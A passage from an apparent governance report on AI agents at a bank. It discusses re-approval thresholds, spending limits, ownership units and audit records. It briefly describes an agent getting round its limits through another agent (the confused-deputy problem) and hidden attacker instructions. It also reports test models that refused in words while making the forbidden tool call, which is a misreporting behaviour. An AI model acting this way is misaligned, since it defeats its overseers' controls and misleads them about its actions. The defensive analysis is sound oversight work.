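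A £50 ceiling built into the refund tool would hold in the same way, but it would not limit the number of refunds. An agent that wrongly paid £50 to each of 2,000 customers would cost the bank £100,000 without exceeding its permission. Citigroup's London desk similarly had controls on individual orders but no hard limit on the whole basket. The bank could add a daily limit on total refunds. The person who set it would then know the most the agent could pay out in a day, even if they could not predict which customers it would pay.

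## When a changed agent needs a new approval

The owner of the bank's refund agent remains responsible for it long after the bank approves it, so someone has to decide which changes require a new approval. One strict approach is the PRA's rule that any variation of a trading algorithm counts as a new algorithm.

### Counting the refund agent's versions

Suppose the bank applied that rule literally to the refund agent. It can choose between two versions of the supplier's model, and three departments have each written a prompt. Each of the six tools can be on or off, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The number of possible agents is therefore

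2 × 3 × 64 = 384.

Six of these versions have no tools and can only talk, while the other 378 can take actions. Testing every version on 300 sample complaints would take 115,200 runs. A computer could manage that, but the control teams would also have to sign off each version, which would take about a year and a half at one per working day. Each rewritten prompt would add 128 versions, and a seventh tool would double the current total to 768.

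In practice the bank runs only three of these agents at a time, one for each department, and could wait to approve a configuration until somebody wanted it, so the literal rule might be bearable in a month with few changes. But correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would need the same approval as switching on the refund tool. Staff would probably stop reporting spelling corrections, and then perhaps some other edits.

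The rule is unworkable if applied literally to an agent with memory. If the agent's notes are part of its configuration, the bank has a new agent that needs a new approval after almost every conversation.

Editing a sentence is a much smaller and more frequent change than creating a regional version of a trading program. Even a trading firm has some room to avoid this result, because the PRA allows leeway over definitions and minor changes.

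### One entry for everything

The bank could use that room to make the opposite mistake by registering a single "customer service agent", treating the prompts and tools as settings, and approving it all once. The cards department's forgotten trial of the refund tool would then have needed no approval, because the tool was already on the list. Anyone who wanted to make a change would have a reason to describe it as already covered.

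The PRA's warning against splitting a significant change into smaller ones helps only if somebody has a significant change in mind. In the bank's case, nobody did. One person deleted six words, another switched on a tool, and the supplier updated its model, but none of them was trying to avoid a test.

The bank would do better to compare the current agent with the last version it tested in full than with the previous version. If it compares each version only with the previous one and accepts any change that raises the rate of wrong refunds by half a percentage point or less, ten accepted changes could raise the rate by five points.

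Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggested a similar safeguard for EU law, a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a large one. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. He thought routine updates should generally not require reassessment, and warned that the periodic check would add to firms' compliance costs. For the refund agent, the cost would be modest if the bank had kept its original test.

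Comparing an agent only with its own past can still miss problems that a change causes in other systems. Schnurr described a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's supplier recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, if the bank's fraud team used a program that read the refund agent's notes, a change in how the agent wrote them could make that program perform worse, even if the agent handled refunds as well as before.

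### Where existing rules draw the line

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets different duties for "substantial" and "material" changes. A "substantial update" to a trading algorithm needs authorisation, as described earlier. A "material update" requires a test that the algorithm still works with the exchange's systems. A designated person must review any "material change" to the live trading environment before it is made, and larger changes need deeper review. For each material change to the software, the firm must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. RTS 6 does not define "substantial" or "material", so a reader cannot tell whether one is larger than the other.

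The lowest threshold may be the most useful for agents. Firms must tell the traders in charge of an algorithm, and the compliance and risk teams, about any change to what their systems do, however small. An automatic message would have shown the refund agent's owner the deleted words the same day, at almost no cost to the bank.

The EU's AI Act has a more elaborate test, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. Many of these are intended for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Handling refunds is not listed. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system whose purpose matches none of the listed uses is not high-risk under that annex. If the bank had an Irish branch, its refund agent would probably be outside the high-risk rules until somebody used it to help decide who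 should get a larger overdraft. The rules would then apply even if a member of staff made the final decision.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A system modified in this way counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

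The size of the edit therefore matters less than its effect and whether anyone planned for it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the supplier's settings screen to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. In another, the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Schnurr could not say for certain that either was a substantial modification, because the answer depends on what the first assessment covered. He pointed out that providers can avoid later assessments by writing the first one broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidance.

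Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a company could license a general chat system, connect it to a tool that ranks job applicants, and become the provider of a high-risk system without altering the chat software. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, rebranding a high-risk system can have the same consequence.

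The EU amended these rules in 2026 but did not change the definition in Article 3(23). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported. A system in use before the relevant date generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Companies with older systems will therefore have a reason to avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the systems safer.

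A separate EU threshold determines when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts it at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explained that if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most capable models.

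The refund agent is far below that line. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the model's size multiplied by the amount of text. Fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, so only the amount of text matters. If the supplier trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, the bank would have to train it on another 5 trillion to reach the line. A set of 10,000 complaints with 1,000 tokens each contains 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of that amount.

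Much smaller amounts of training can change what a model does, as the experiments with insecure code showed. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge also reports that organisations have fine-tuned models on fairly small datasets and quickly altered their capabilities. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the developer never creates a new model. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would therefore not have counted as one. Computing power is a workable way to decide who has to document a model, but it would not help the bank decide when to repeat its tests.

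Applied to the refund agent, the thresholds give very different answers:

| Change | PRA's rule on variations, read literally | AI Act, if the agent were high-risk | EU computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee deletes six words from the prompt | New approval | New assessment if accuracy suffers and nobody planned for the change | Not reached |
| The cards department switches on the refund tool | New approval | New assessment, unless the first one covered it | Not reached |
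| The supplier updates its model | New approval | Depends on what the first assessment covered | Does not apply |
| The bank fine-tunes the model on 10,000 complaints | New approval | Depends on the effect and on what the bank planned | Missed by a factor of 500,000 |
| Staff start using the agent to assess creditworthiness | New approval | New assessment, because the purpose has changed | Not reached |

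The AI Act's test comes closest to what the bank needs, because it takes account of purpose and effects. But it requires comparing the system with one that somebody has already assessed, and Schnurr noted that general-purpose systems usually have no such baseline. A bank that wants to apply the test therefore has to create the baseline itself. An agent might also end up in a high-risk use while pursuing a broader task, without anyone having decided on that use.

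### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning. If a manufacturer needs new permission for every significant improvement, patients may keep using older software. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device.

In its plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and release each one, and the results a changed device must achieve. It also assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and in combination. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The device must keep the same intended use, and any change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules.

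A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might, for example, get permission to retrain it on scans from other makes of scanner. The plan would set the minimum share of strokes the retrained software had to detect. If it detected a smaller share, the company could not release it under the plan.

European and British rules contain smaller versions of this idea. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after its release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. A British example is a trading control with settings that staff can choose without permission.

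An agent is harder to fit into such a plan than stroke software, which does one job and gives answers that a radiologist can check. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough to test, so "staff may improve the prompt" would be far too vague. The manufacturer also has to persuade an outside regulator that its range of changes is sensible, whereas a bank would approve its own. A busy department would always prefer a wider range, so the people who want to make the changes should not set it.

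### A range for the refund agent

For the refund agent, an approved range might look like this:

| Part | Allowed under the existing approval | Needs a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Switching between the two tested versions | Any other version |
| Prompt | Changes to greetings, layout and opening hours | Changes to the conditions for a refund |
| Tools | Switching a department's approved tools off and on again, except the one that passes a case to staff | Any tool outside the department's approved list |
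| Spending | Lower limits | More than £50 for one refund, or £2,000 in a day across the bank |
| Memory | Notes that the agent uses only for the same customer; policy files from a named editor | Notes that carry over from one customer to another |
| Fine-tuning | None | Any |

The tool that passes cases to staff has to stay on because removing a tool does not always make an agent safer. An agent that cannot hand over a difficult complaint may settle it with a refund.

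Suppose the complaints department may use all six tools, current accounts may use every tool except refunds, and the cards department can neither issue refunds nor change contact details. With the handover tool always on, complaints has 2⁵ = 32 tool combinations, current accounts has 16 and cards has 8. Three approvals would cover all 112 of these configurations across two model versions. The other 272 would be prohibited until somebody justified allowing them.

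The bank would test only each department's full set of tools and the combinations that staff actually used, and assume that the rest of the 112 were no more dangerous. That assumption could be wrong, so the bank should test any new combination on the first day someone uses it.

Even permitted edits to a prompt should trigger the tests automatically, because the change of ending that made such a difference in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests could easily have been mistaken for a change of tone. The bank should run each sample complaint several times and check what the agent did with its tools as well as what it wrote. Some samples should be recent complaints that the prompt writers have not seen, or they may write prompts to suit the test.

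Spending limits would reduce the losses from errors that get through. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to set limits on the value and number of orders before they release a trading algorithm. With a ceiling of £2,000 a day and a weekly check of refunds, the agent could pay out at most £14,000 between checks. The ceiling would not stop the agent from refusing valid claims or changing a customer's address at a fraudster's request, so changes to contact details need their own limit and a confirmation sent to the old address.

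Staff could also use the weekly check to decide when the approval ends. For example, they could examine 100 randomly chosen refunds each week and suspend the approval if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, they would suspend it by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, they would suspend it in about 74% of weeks. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but produce more false alarms, and people would start to ignore it if there were too many.

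A failed test, the withdrawal of an approved model version, or the use of the agent for a new kind of decision should end the approval without any calculation. The departure of the agent's owner should too, because Schnurr listed changes in human oversight and in responsibility for monitoring among those that can alter a system's risks. The approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, because customers and their complaints change even if the agent doesn't.

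When an approval ends, the bank can return to an earlier, tested configuration or have staff handle all refunds. It should avoid improvising a fix on the live system, because when Knight Capital tried this, it spread the faulty function to seven more servers. Staff should be free to lower a limit or switch off the refund tool immediately and explain afterwards.

When a changed agent needs a new approval, the bank should release it gradually. Firms in the FCA's review of algorithmic trading began with small pilot trades and checked them closely. The bank could send one complaint in 50 to the new version and have a person review every refund before the agent pays it.

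### When the supplier makes the change

The range depends on the two model versions staying as they were when the bank tested them, and the bank controls neither. Its main defence is version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of a model instead of the general name that leads to the newest. Developers commonly offer both, and a customer that requests a dated version should keep getting it after a newer one appears.

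Pinning normally fixes the trained model, but the supplier may still alter the software around it, as Anthropic did when it changed Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. Suppliers also test new versions by sending them some users' live requests at random, a practice Schnurr described as common. The bank's contract should keep its agent out of these tests and require notice of changes to filters and default settings. The bank should also run its sample complaints through the agent every night, because the supplier may not realise that a change matters.

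A pinned version works only until the supplier retires the model. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If the bank needs four weeks for tests and two for sign-offs, a 60-day notice period leaves 18 days to choose a replacement and fix any problems the tests reveal. On the retirement date, the old version stops working even if the bank has not approved a replacement. A good contract would provide a longer notice period and let the bank run both versions side by side for part of it.

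Whether the bank can get those terms depends on its size. TheCityUK, an industry body, warned in its submission *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that firms may know less than the big technology companies and have little leverage over them. It asked the FCA to take this into account when supervising how firms manage AI suppliers. TheCityUK represents the firms that would benefit from such leniency, but its complaint is plausible, particularly for a small bank that has to accept a supplier's standard terms.

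UK rules leave the responsibility with the bank. Under RTS 6, a trading firm can use a supplier's test environment but remains fully responsible for testing its algorithms. For important outsourced services, the PRA expects contracts to include rights to information, access and audit. The bank can use these rights to check the supplier's security and release procedures, but it can learn how a new model will interpret its refund policy only by testing the model on complaints from its own customers.

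The EU's 2026 amendments help more with information. When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing where the new provider needs it. Companies that supply models for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and help they will provide. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines. But an original provider can avoid the first duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Neither duty covers an agent that only handles refunds.

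Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if the failure of its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the UK financial system. Financial regulators can then directly set requirements for those services and demand information about them. TheCityUK thought the regime could in principle cover AI providers. The Treasury had not designated any companies by January 2026, when Parliament's Treasury Committee pressed it to act.

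Designation would help with some supplier-made changes, because a designated company must assess and test changes to its critical services before making them. But the regime mainly addresses disruption across the financial system. A model update that made one bank's agent slightly too generous would not disrupt that system, and the supplier could have tested the update properly by its own standards. Designation also does not relieve banks of their own duties.

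The bank therefore needs a plan in case the old model becomes unavailable and the new one has failed its tests. A second supplier's model could take over if the bank had already tested and approved it. Otherwise the complaints would go back to staff, and the bank would need enough people who still knew how to decide refunds.

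## What the unit of ownership should be

An approval can lapse when an agent's owner leaves only if the bank has decided what that person owned. This is fairly easy for a trading algorithm, because the program, its purpose and its approved version are almost the same thing, but for the refund agent they are separate. The bank could name an owner for the base model, the exact configuration, a single running copy of the agent, the business process it serves, its set of permissions, or each instruction somebody gives it. This choice, the unit of ownership, determines who has to explain a wrong refund.

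Staff must be able to identify the unit of ownership, and it should stay the same through routine changes such as a new greeting in a prompt. One person should control it and understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Every harmful action should fall under exactly one owner, because nobody will explain an action that has no owner, and two owners may each leave the explanation to the other.

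We can try these tests on three faults from the bank's bad week: the six words a complaints employee deleted, the supplier's model update, and the cards department's forgotten trial of the refund tool. A fourth case is more awkward. Suppose a shop charges a customer twice, and the customer writes to both the complaints and the cards departments. Each department's agent confirms the duplicate charge and refunds it, though either refund would have been correct without the other.

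### The base model

Banks have assigned owners to their models for years. These models are often statistical formulas, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (Supervisory Statement 1/23, 2023) distinguishes a model's owner from the people who develop it and the people who rely on its output. The owner is accountable for how the bank develops and uses the model, and for keeping its performance within expectations. A senior manager takes overall responsibility for the bank's framework for managing models.

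The statement took effect on 17 May 2024, but the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) limits it to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A small bank without that permission could run a refund agent and fall outside the statement.

The owner of a model that predicts loan defaults has a manageable job, because the bank usually built the model for one purpose and can later compare its estimates with the borrowers who defaulted. For the refund agent, the model owner would probably be whoever in the technology team chose the rented model. Staff could easily find that person, and the owner would stay the same when the prompts were edited. But the supplier controls the training, and the owner could have prevented only the fault that came from the supplier's update, by testing the new version first. If the personnel department used the same model to summarise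 job applications, the same owner would answer for the summaries too. Assigning ownership by model would therefore give every harmful action exactly one owner, but often someone who had no say in the action.

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to look beyond the model. Classical model risk management expects a stable relation between inputs and outputs, but an agent's results come from the series of steps it takes. Many of the serious failures the paper describes, such as skipped approvals and unsafe use of tools, occur while the agent is working, so testing only the model might not reveal them.

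American regulators have stopped applying their model guidance to agents, at least for now. Their 2011 guidance gave a model's owner ultimate accountability for its use and performance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced it with a revision that the Fed expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and jointly issued the guidance, said the revision excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information about both.

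An American bank therefore cannot use the current model guidance to decide who should own its agent. KPMG noted that supervisors will still criticise insufficient risk management when they link it to unsafe or unsound practices. Excluding agents from the guidance seems reasonable if the alternative was to apply a rule about formulas to something quite different, but banks are already deploying agents and have to choose a unit of ownership themselves.

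### Configurations and running copies

A configuration is much more precise than a model. If the bank saves every part of the agent each time something changes, it can tell exactly which configuration made a given refund, and the owner would be whoever approved that configuration. But the employee who deleted six words created a configuration that nobody had approved, so it would have no owner when the bank most needed one.

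The bank could instead assign ownership of a configuration to the last person who edited it. The complaints employee would then answer for the model, the tools and the memory, not just the sentence they edited. This rule also wouldn't work for an agent that saves notes, because the agent itself is sometimes the last editor.

An instance is one running copy of the agent, working on one case. Its owner would be the staff member on duty, who could read the customer's message, look at the account and judge whether a refund was right. A single case is much easier to understand than a model. The instance may be the natural unit for a coding agent, because one engineer starts the agent, watches it and decides whether to keep the result.

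At the bank, though, a customer starts each instance by writing in. If the bank divided its 10,000 complaints a month among 20 members of staff, each would own 500 instances. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 83 hours a month, more than half of most people's working time, and the bank would lose much of the benefit of automation. IMDA similarly warned that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

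Instance owners may also miss a fault that affects many cases. If the shortened prompt caused 200 wrong refunds, each of the 20 staff would own about ten of them, but nobody would own the prompt.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty that resembles this kind of ownership. A company that deploys a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act lets the company organise its staff as it likes, so one person could oversee a whole system or several could take turns. These overseers perform a task, but the legal obligation remains with the company. A bank could comply by assigning a capable person to monitor the system without deciding who is responsible for the prompt. Article 26 does not require an overseer for the refund agent unless the agent falls into a high-risk category.

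### The use case

A use case is the job an organisation wants the agent to do, such as settling complaints about current accounts. Its owner would be the head of the department that uses the agent. This unit still applies when the model, prompts or tools change, because the job stays the same. The owner also needs less technical knowledge, since a head of complaints can tell when a customer deserves a refund even if they know very little about how a language model works.

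Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), moved in this direction in November 2025 with draft guidelines that distinguish AI models, the systems that contain them, and the use cases to which firms apply them. According to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, firms would keep an inventory of all three but assess the importance of each use case, based on its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on the AI. A chatbot that explains opening hours and one that approves loans could run on the same model but need very different controls.

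MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that boards and senior managers must provide effective oversight with clear accountabilities, and that firms should judge how best to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. The sections on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls from October 2028. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

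Industry likes this unit too. ASIFMA (2026), which represents financial firms in Asia, told MAS that oversight should depend on context, use and impact. IBM, which sells software for governing AI, advised companies to govern by use case rather than by model. But IBM defined a use case as the model, system and deployment together. A bank that replaced its model would then arguably have a new use case and lose the stability that made the unit attractive, so it should define the use case by the job alone.

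Use-case ownership works well for the deleted words, because the head of complaints runs the department where the deletion happened. The cards department's forgotten trial is a harder case. If the head of cards owns only the approved job, which never included refunds, nobody is responsible for the wrong refunds. The bank can fix this by making each head answerable for everything their department's agent does, approved or not.

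The gap in ownership is harder for the bank to close in the case of the double refund. The head of complaints and the head of cards each own one refund, and each refund looks correct in that department's records. The bank could appoint one owner for refunds across all departments, who would have a clear reason to check for duplicates. But a single conversation can involve a refund, a new address and a letter. If each had a separate owner, several people would again be responsible for one badly handled case.

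The department heads also have little control over the model or the tools. They can perhaps refuse a new version if somebody tells them about it in time.

### Permissions

The bank could assign ownership to whoever grants the agent each permission. The person who lets the agent issue refunds would answer for those refunds, just as a manager who gives an employee a company credit card has to explain why the employee needed one. That person would be someone on the bank's technology or security teams.

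Permissions do well on most of the tests. An agent's list of permissions is short and exact, a new prompt doesn't change it, and one person can control it and understand what it allows. Assigning ownership by permissions would have caught the cards department's forgotten trial. For an agent with a few well-defined tools, permissions may be the easiest unit to manage.

Permissions are less suitable as the unit of ownership for agents that use a computer the way a person does, through a browser and a screen. IMDA pointed out that such an agent can take any action a human could take on the machine, without needing a specific tool. The owner would learn little about the possible harm from a permission such as "may use a laptop".

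The more serious weakness is that the agent can do harm within its limits. If it wrongly refunded £40, the permission owner could truthfully say that the £50 ceiling had worked, and refusing a valid refund needs no permission at all. Also, if one person lets the agent read account records and another lets it write to customers, neither permission is dangerous alone, so neither person clearly answers for a leak that needed both. The bank would have to make one person the owner of all the permissions, and that person would need to know why each department wanted each tool.

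### Whoever gives the instruction

A rule that the person who instructs the agent owns the result roughly matches how people think about other tools, and it discourages employees from blaming the software for work they asked it to do. An analyst who has an agent draft a report and then sends it out should expect to answer for any mistakes in it. IMDA's framework includes end-user responsibility and recommends telling users what actions an agent can take, what data it can access and what their responsibilities are.

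This rule fails for the refund agent because the person who instructs it in each case is usually the customer. A customer who writes "please refund my duplicate charge" cannot be the bank's named owner for the agent. If an attacker hides instructions in a document, the rule would name the attacker as the owner.

The bank might count only standing instructions. Whoever wrote the complaints prompt would then own every refund made under it, possibly thousands, and may be a junior employee with no authority over refunds. If three people had each written a paragraph of the prompt, the bank would have to decide whose paragraph caused the payment. Every action also depends on the customer's message, so no single instruction fully determines the result.

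| Unit | Whom it names at the bank | Identifiable | Survives routine change | One person controls it | Owner can understand it | One owner for each harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Whoever chose the model | Yes | Yes | No, the supplier does | Only in part | Yes, but often the wrong person |
| Exact configuration | Whoever approved it | Yes, if saved | No | No | In part | No; unapproved versions have none |
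| Running instance | Staff on duty | Yes | No; it ends with the case | Partly | Yes | Yes, but nobody owns a repeated fault |
| Use case | Head of the department | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, where departments overlap |
| Permissions | Technology or security staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for narrow tools | No; harm within the limits is missed |
| Instruction | The prompt's author, or a customer | Yes, if saved | No | Only the wording | The words, not their effects | No; several instructions combine |

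The use case comes closest to a good single unit. Its main defects are that departments overlap and that the owner lacks control over shared parts of the agent. Permissions give an owner more control but are too narrow to cover bad judgement. Because the two units have different weaknesses, a bank could reasonably use both.

### Owners in layers

In a layered scheme, the bank attaches several names to the agent and gives each person a different duty. For the refund agent it might look like this:

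| Role | Who might hold it | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case owner | The head of each department | The prompt, the quality of decisions, and whether the agent should be doing the job |
| Platform owner | The head of the technology team | Model versions, shared tools, tests of updates, and warnings to departments |
| Control owner | A risk manager | Refund limits, the approved list of tools, and the means of stopping the agent |
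| Senior manager | The head of retail banking | Appointing the others, dividing the work among them, and settling disputes |

Parts of this scheme already exist. Trading firms give risk controls their own owners, and PwC Singapore separates its use-case owner from the team that configures the agents. MAS's draft inventory of models, systems and use cases would give a firm three lists to which it could add owners' names. IMDA, which also did not pick a single unit, advised organisations to define the responsibilities of the people involved, including outside suppliers, because accountability can become diffuse when many contribute at different stages.

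Dividing ownership by layer makes it fairly clear who was responsible for each fault in the bank's bad week. The head of complaints answers for the deleted words. The platform owner answers for accepting the supplier's update without a test, or for failing to warn the departments about it. Two people answer for the refund tool that the cards department left on. The head of cards should have known what the department's agent was doing, and the control owner should have noticed a tool outside the approved list. Because they failed at different things, the bank can ask each a specific question.

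Nobody owns the double refund still, because no department ran both agents, the refund tool worked, and each payment was below the ceiling. The bank has to assign someone to look for harm that arises between departments. The control owner is a sensible choice, because a check for duplicate refunds is a limit on the tool, which the tool can enforce whichever department's agent makes the request.

Putting the agent under one senior manager is also difficult. The heads of complaints, cards and current accounts all report to the head of retail banking, but the technology team probably reports to the chief operations officer and the risk manager to the chief risk officer. The bank can write in the head of retail banking's statement of responsibilities that he or she answers for the whole refund agent, while the other two executives remain responsible for technology and risk. For this to work,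 the head of retail banking would need the right to demand information from the other executives' staff and to stop using the agent without those executives' consent.

### When each owner blames another

The obvious objection to layers is that they spread blame. The scheme puts five people below the senior manager (three use-case owners, a platform owner and a control owner), and any two of them could dispute a boundary. The head of complaints might say that the prompt was fine until the model changed. The platform owner might reply that the new model passed its tests and the prompt was badly written. The control owner could add that every payment was within the limit, and all three might be right.

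Citigroup's experience gives the objection some weight. Its trading controls had owners, but London still lacked the limit on basket size that New York had. A bank that adds owners may therefore only add people who can say they looked after their own part.

People usually reply that the bank can name one of them as the tie-breaking owner, who answers first whenever the others disagree or nobody comes forward. For the refund agent, this owner should normally be the head of the department whose agent acted. If the complaints agent pays the wrong customer, the head of complaints has to stop further payments, have the bank contact customers, and find out what happened. The head can pass the matter on only after another owner accepts it in writing. If two departments are involved, as in the double refund, the senior manager chooses one of their heads within a day.

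The tie-breaker, who has to answer first, needs the power to switch off the refund tool, refuse a model update and see the technology team's test results. Without these powers, the tie-breaker is only a convenient person to blame. The bank should probably settle the powers before it names someone, since some department heads would rightly refuse the job without them.

The other owners may also become less careful. The platform owner may treat a warning about a new model as less urgent, knowing that the head of complaints always gets the first call. The bank can reduce this risk by separating the duty to respond from the later judgement about fault. The head of complaints would still have to handle the refunds, but the platform owner would face the consequences if the investigation found that he or she had ignored a failed test.

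A tie-breaking rule cannot determine who is legally responsible. Naming the head of complaints as tie-breaker would not make that person a senior manager or protect an executive who had ignored repeated complaints about the agent.

Several owners and a tie-breaking rule would be excessive for an agent that summarises meeting notes, which needs only one use-case owner. A bank should add layers of ownership when an agent can move money or alter records, or when several departments share it. Even then, one person in a small firm can hold two roles, as long as someone else is the control owner.

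### Agents that create other agents

Some agents divide a job and start other agents to do the pieces. Suppose a customer disputes 40 charges over two years. The refund agent might start one helper for each year's statements, write a prompt for each, and combine their findings. The helpers may exist for only a minute, and no employee approved them or wrote their prompts.

IMDA described three common ways for agents to work together. They can work in sequence, with each agent's output becoming the next one's input. A supervising agent can coordinate specialists. Agents can also form a "swarm", working at the same time and handing tasks to one another. The refund agent and its helpers follow the supervisor pattern, which is the easiest for assigning ownership because every helper can be traced to one parent agent.

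Under the simplest rule, inheritance, a helper belongs to the use-case owner of the agent that created it, as do any helpers it creates in turn. Not knowing about a particular helper doesn't excuse the owner, because the decision that needed approval was whether to let the agent create helpers. An approval for the refund agent should therefore cover whether it may create helpers, how many, and for which jobs.

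A helper should also never have more power than its parent. That is easy to arrange for a list of tools, but spending limits need more care. Suppose the refund agent can start five helpers, each of those can start five, and each of those can start five more. The total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

If the bank's software applied the £2,000 daily limit to each agent separately, the 156 agents could together pay out £312,000 a day. All of them must share a single £2,000 limit, and the control owner should insist on this before anyone allows the agent to create any helpers.

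Inheritance does not settle what happens when an agent calls on an existing agent that belongs to somebody else. Suppose the current accounts agent has no refund tool but can send requests to the complaints agent, which has one. It could get around its own limits by asking the complaints agent to make a refund. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of one without. The refund tool should check whether the department that first made the request could have issued the refund itself, which requires the request to carry a reliable record of its origin.

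Mistakes can pass between agents in the same way. IMDA gave the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, causing other agents to order too much or too little stock. At the bank, the cards agent might report a duplicate charge that never happened, and the complaints agent might refund it. Under the tie-breaking rule, the head of complaints answers first because the complaints agent made the payment. The head of cards then has to explain the false report. This seems fairer than blaming the owner of whichever agent made the first mistake, since the complaints agent had the last chance to check the account before paying.

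Some helpers may run on an outside company's servers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that firms in Singapore will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. The same approach would suit the refund agent. A helper from a supplier would have an owner inside the bank, and the agent could use only suppliers that the platform owner had approved. A customer's own AI agent is different, because the bank did not choose it and cannot inspect it. The bank should treat its messages like any other message from a customer, which may be false.

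The platform owner should also make each helper stop when its job ends, and revoke its permissions at the same time. A helper that keeps running after the dispute is over, with access to the bank's refund tool, poses the same kind of danger as Knight Capital's forgotten code.

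## How an agent's actions are traced to its owner

A helper agent that runs for a minute can make a payment that somebody questions six months later. By then the bank may have changed the agent's prompt, model and owner. The bank can still identify who owned the agent at the time, but only if its software recorded enough when the payment happened. A single algorithm code can link a trade to the algorithm's owner, but tracing an agent's action requires several records that refer to one another.

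### Seven records for one refund

Suppose a customer writes to her bank's complaints department at 10:02 to say that a shoe shop has charged her £38 twice. The bank's software starts a running copy of the complaints agent and loads its current configuration. The agent reads her account record, searches the refund policy and finds the duplicate charge. At 10:04 it calls the refund tool to pay her £38. The tool checks that this agent is allowed to issue refunds of that size, then pays.

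To establish later who answers for the payment, the bank needs seven entries:

| Record | Entry for this refund | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Complaints agent, run 48213 | Which department's agent paid, and in which conversation |
| Configuration version | C-31 | Which prompt, model and tools were in use |
| Instructing person | The customer; the employee who last edited the prompt | Who asked for the refund, and who wrote the standing instructions |
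| Delegated authority | Head of complaints; refunds up to £50; expires 2 May | Who allowed the agent to pay, and within what limits |
| Tool call | Refund £38 to the customer's account, 10:04 | What the agent requested |
| Approval | None needed for a customer's first refund this year | Whether a person checked the payment |
| Result | Paid, with a payment reference | Whether the money moved |

The investigator can use the agent identifier and the date to look up the owner in the bank's register. The other entries show whether anyone else should also explain what happened. Without a configuration version, for example, the bank would know that the complaints agent had paid, but not whether it was using the shortened prompt or the supplier's new model at the time.

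The software around the agent should write these entries, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, models sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call.

Staff may also forget to update a version number. Software can avoid this problem by computing a hash of the configuration, a short code that changes if even one character does. When the complaints employee deleted six words, the new hash would have matched no approved version. Nobody can recover the prompt from the hash, so the bank also has to save the text.

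### Identifiers for agents

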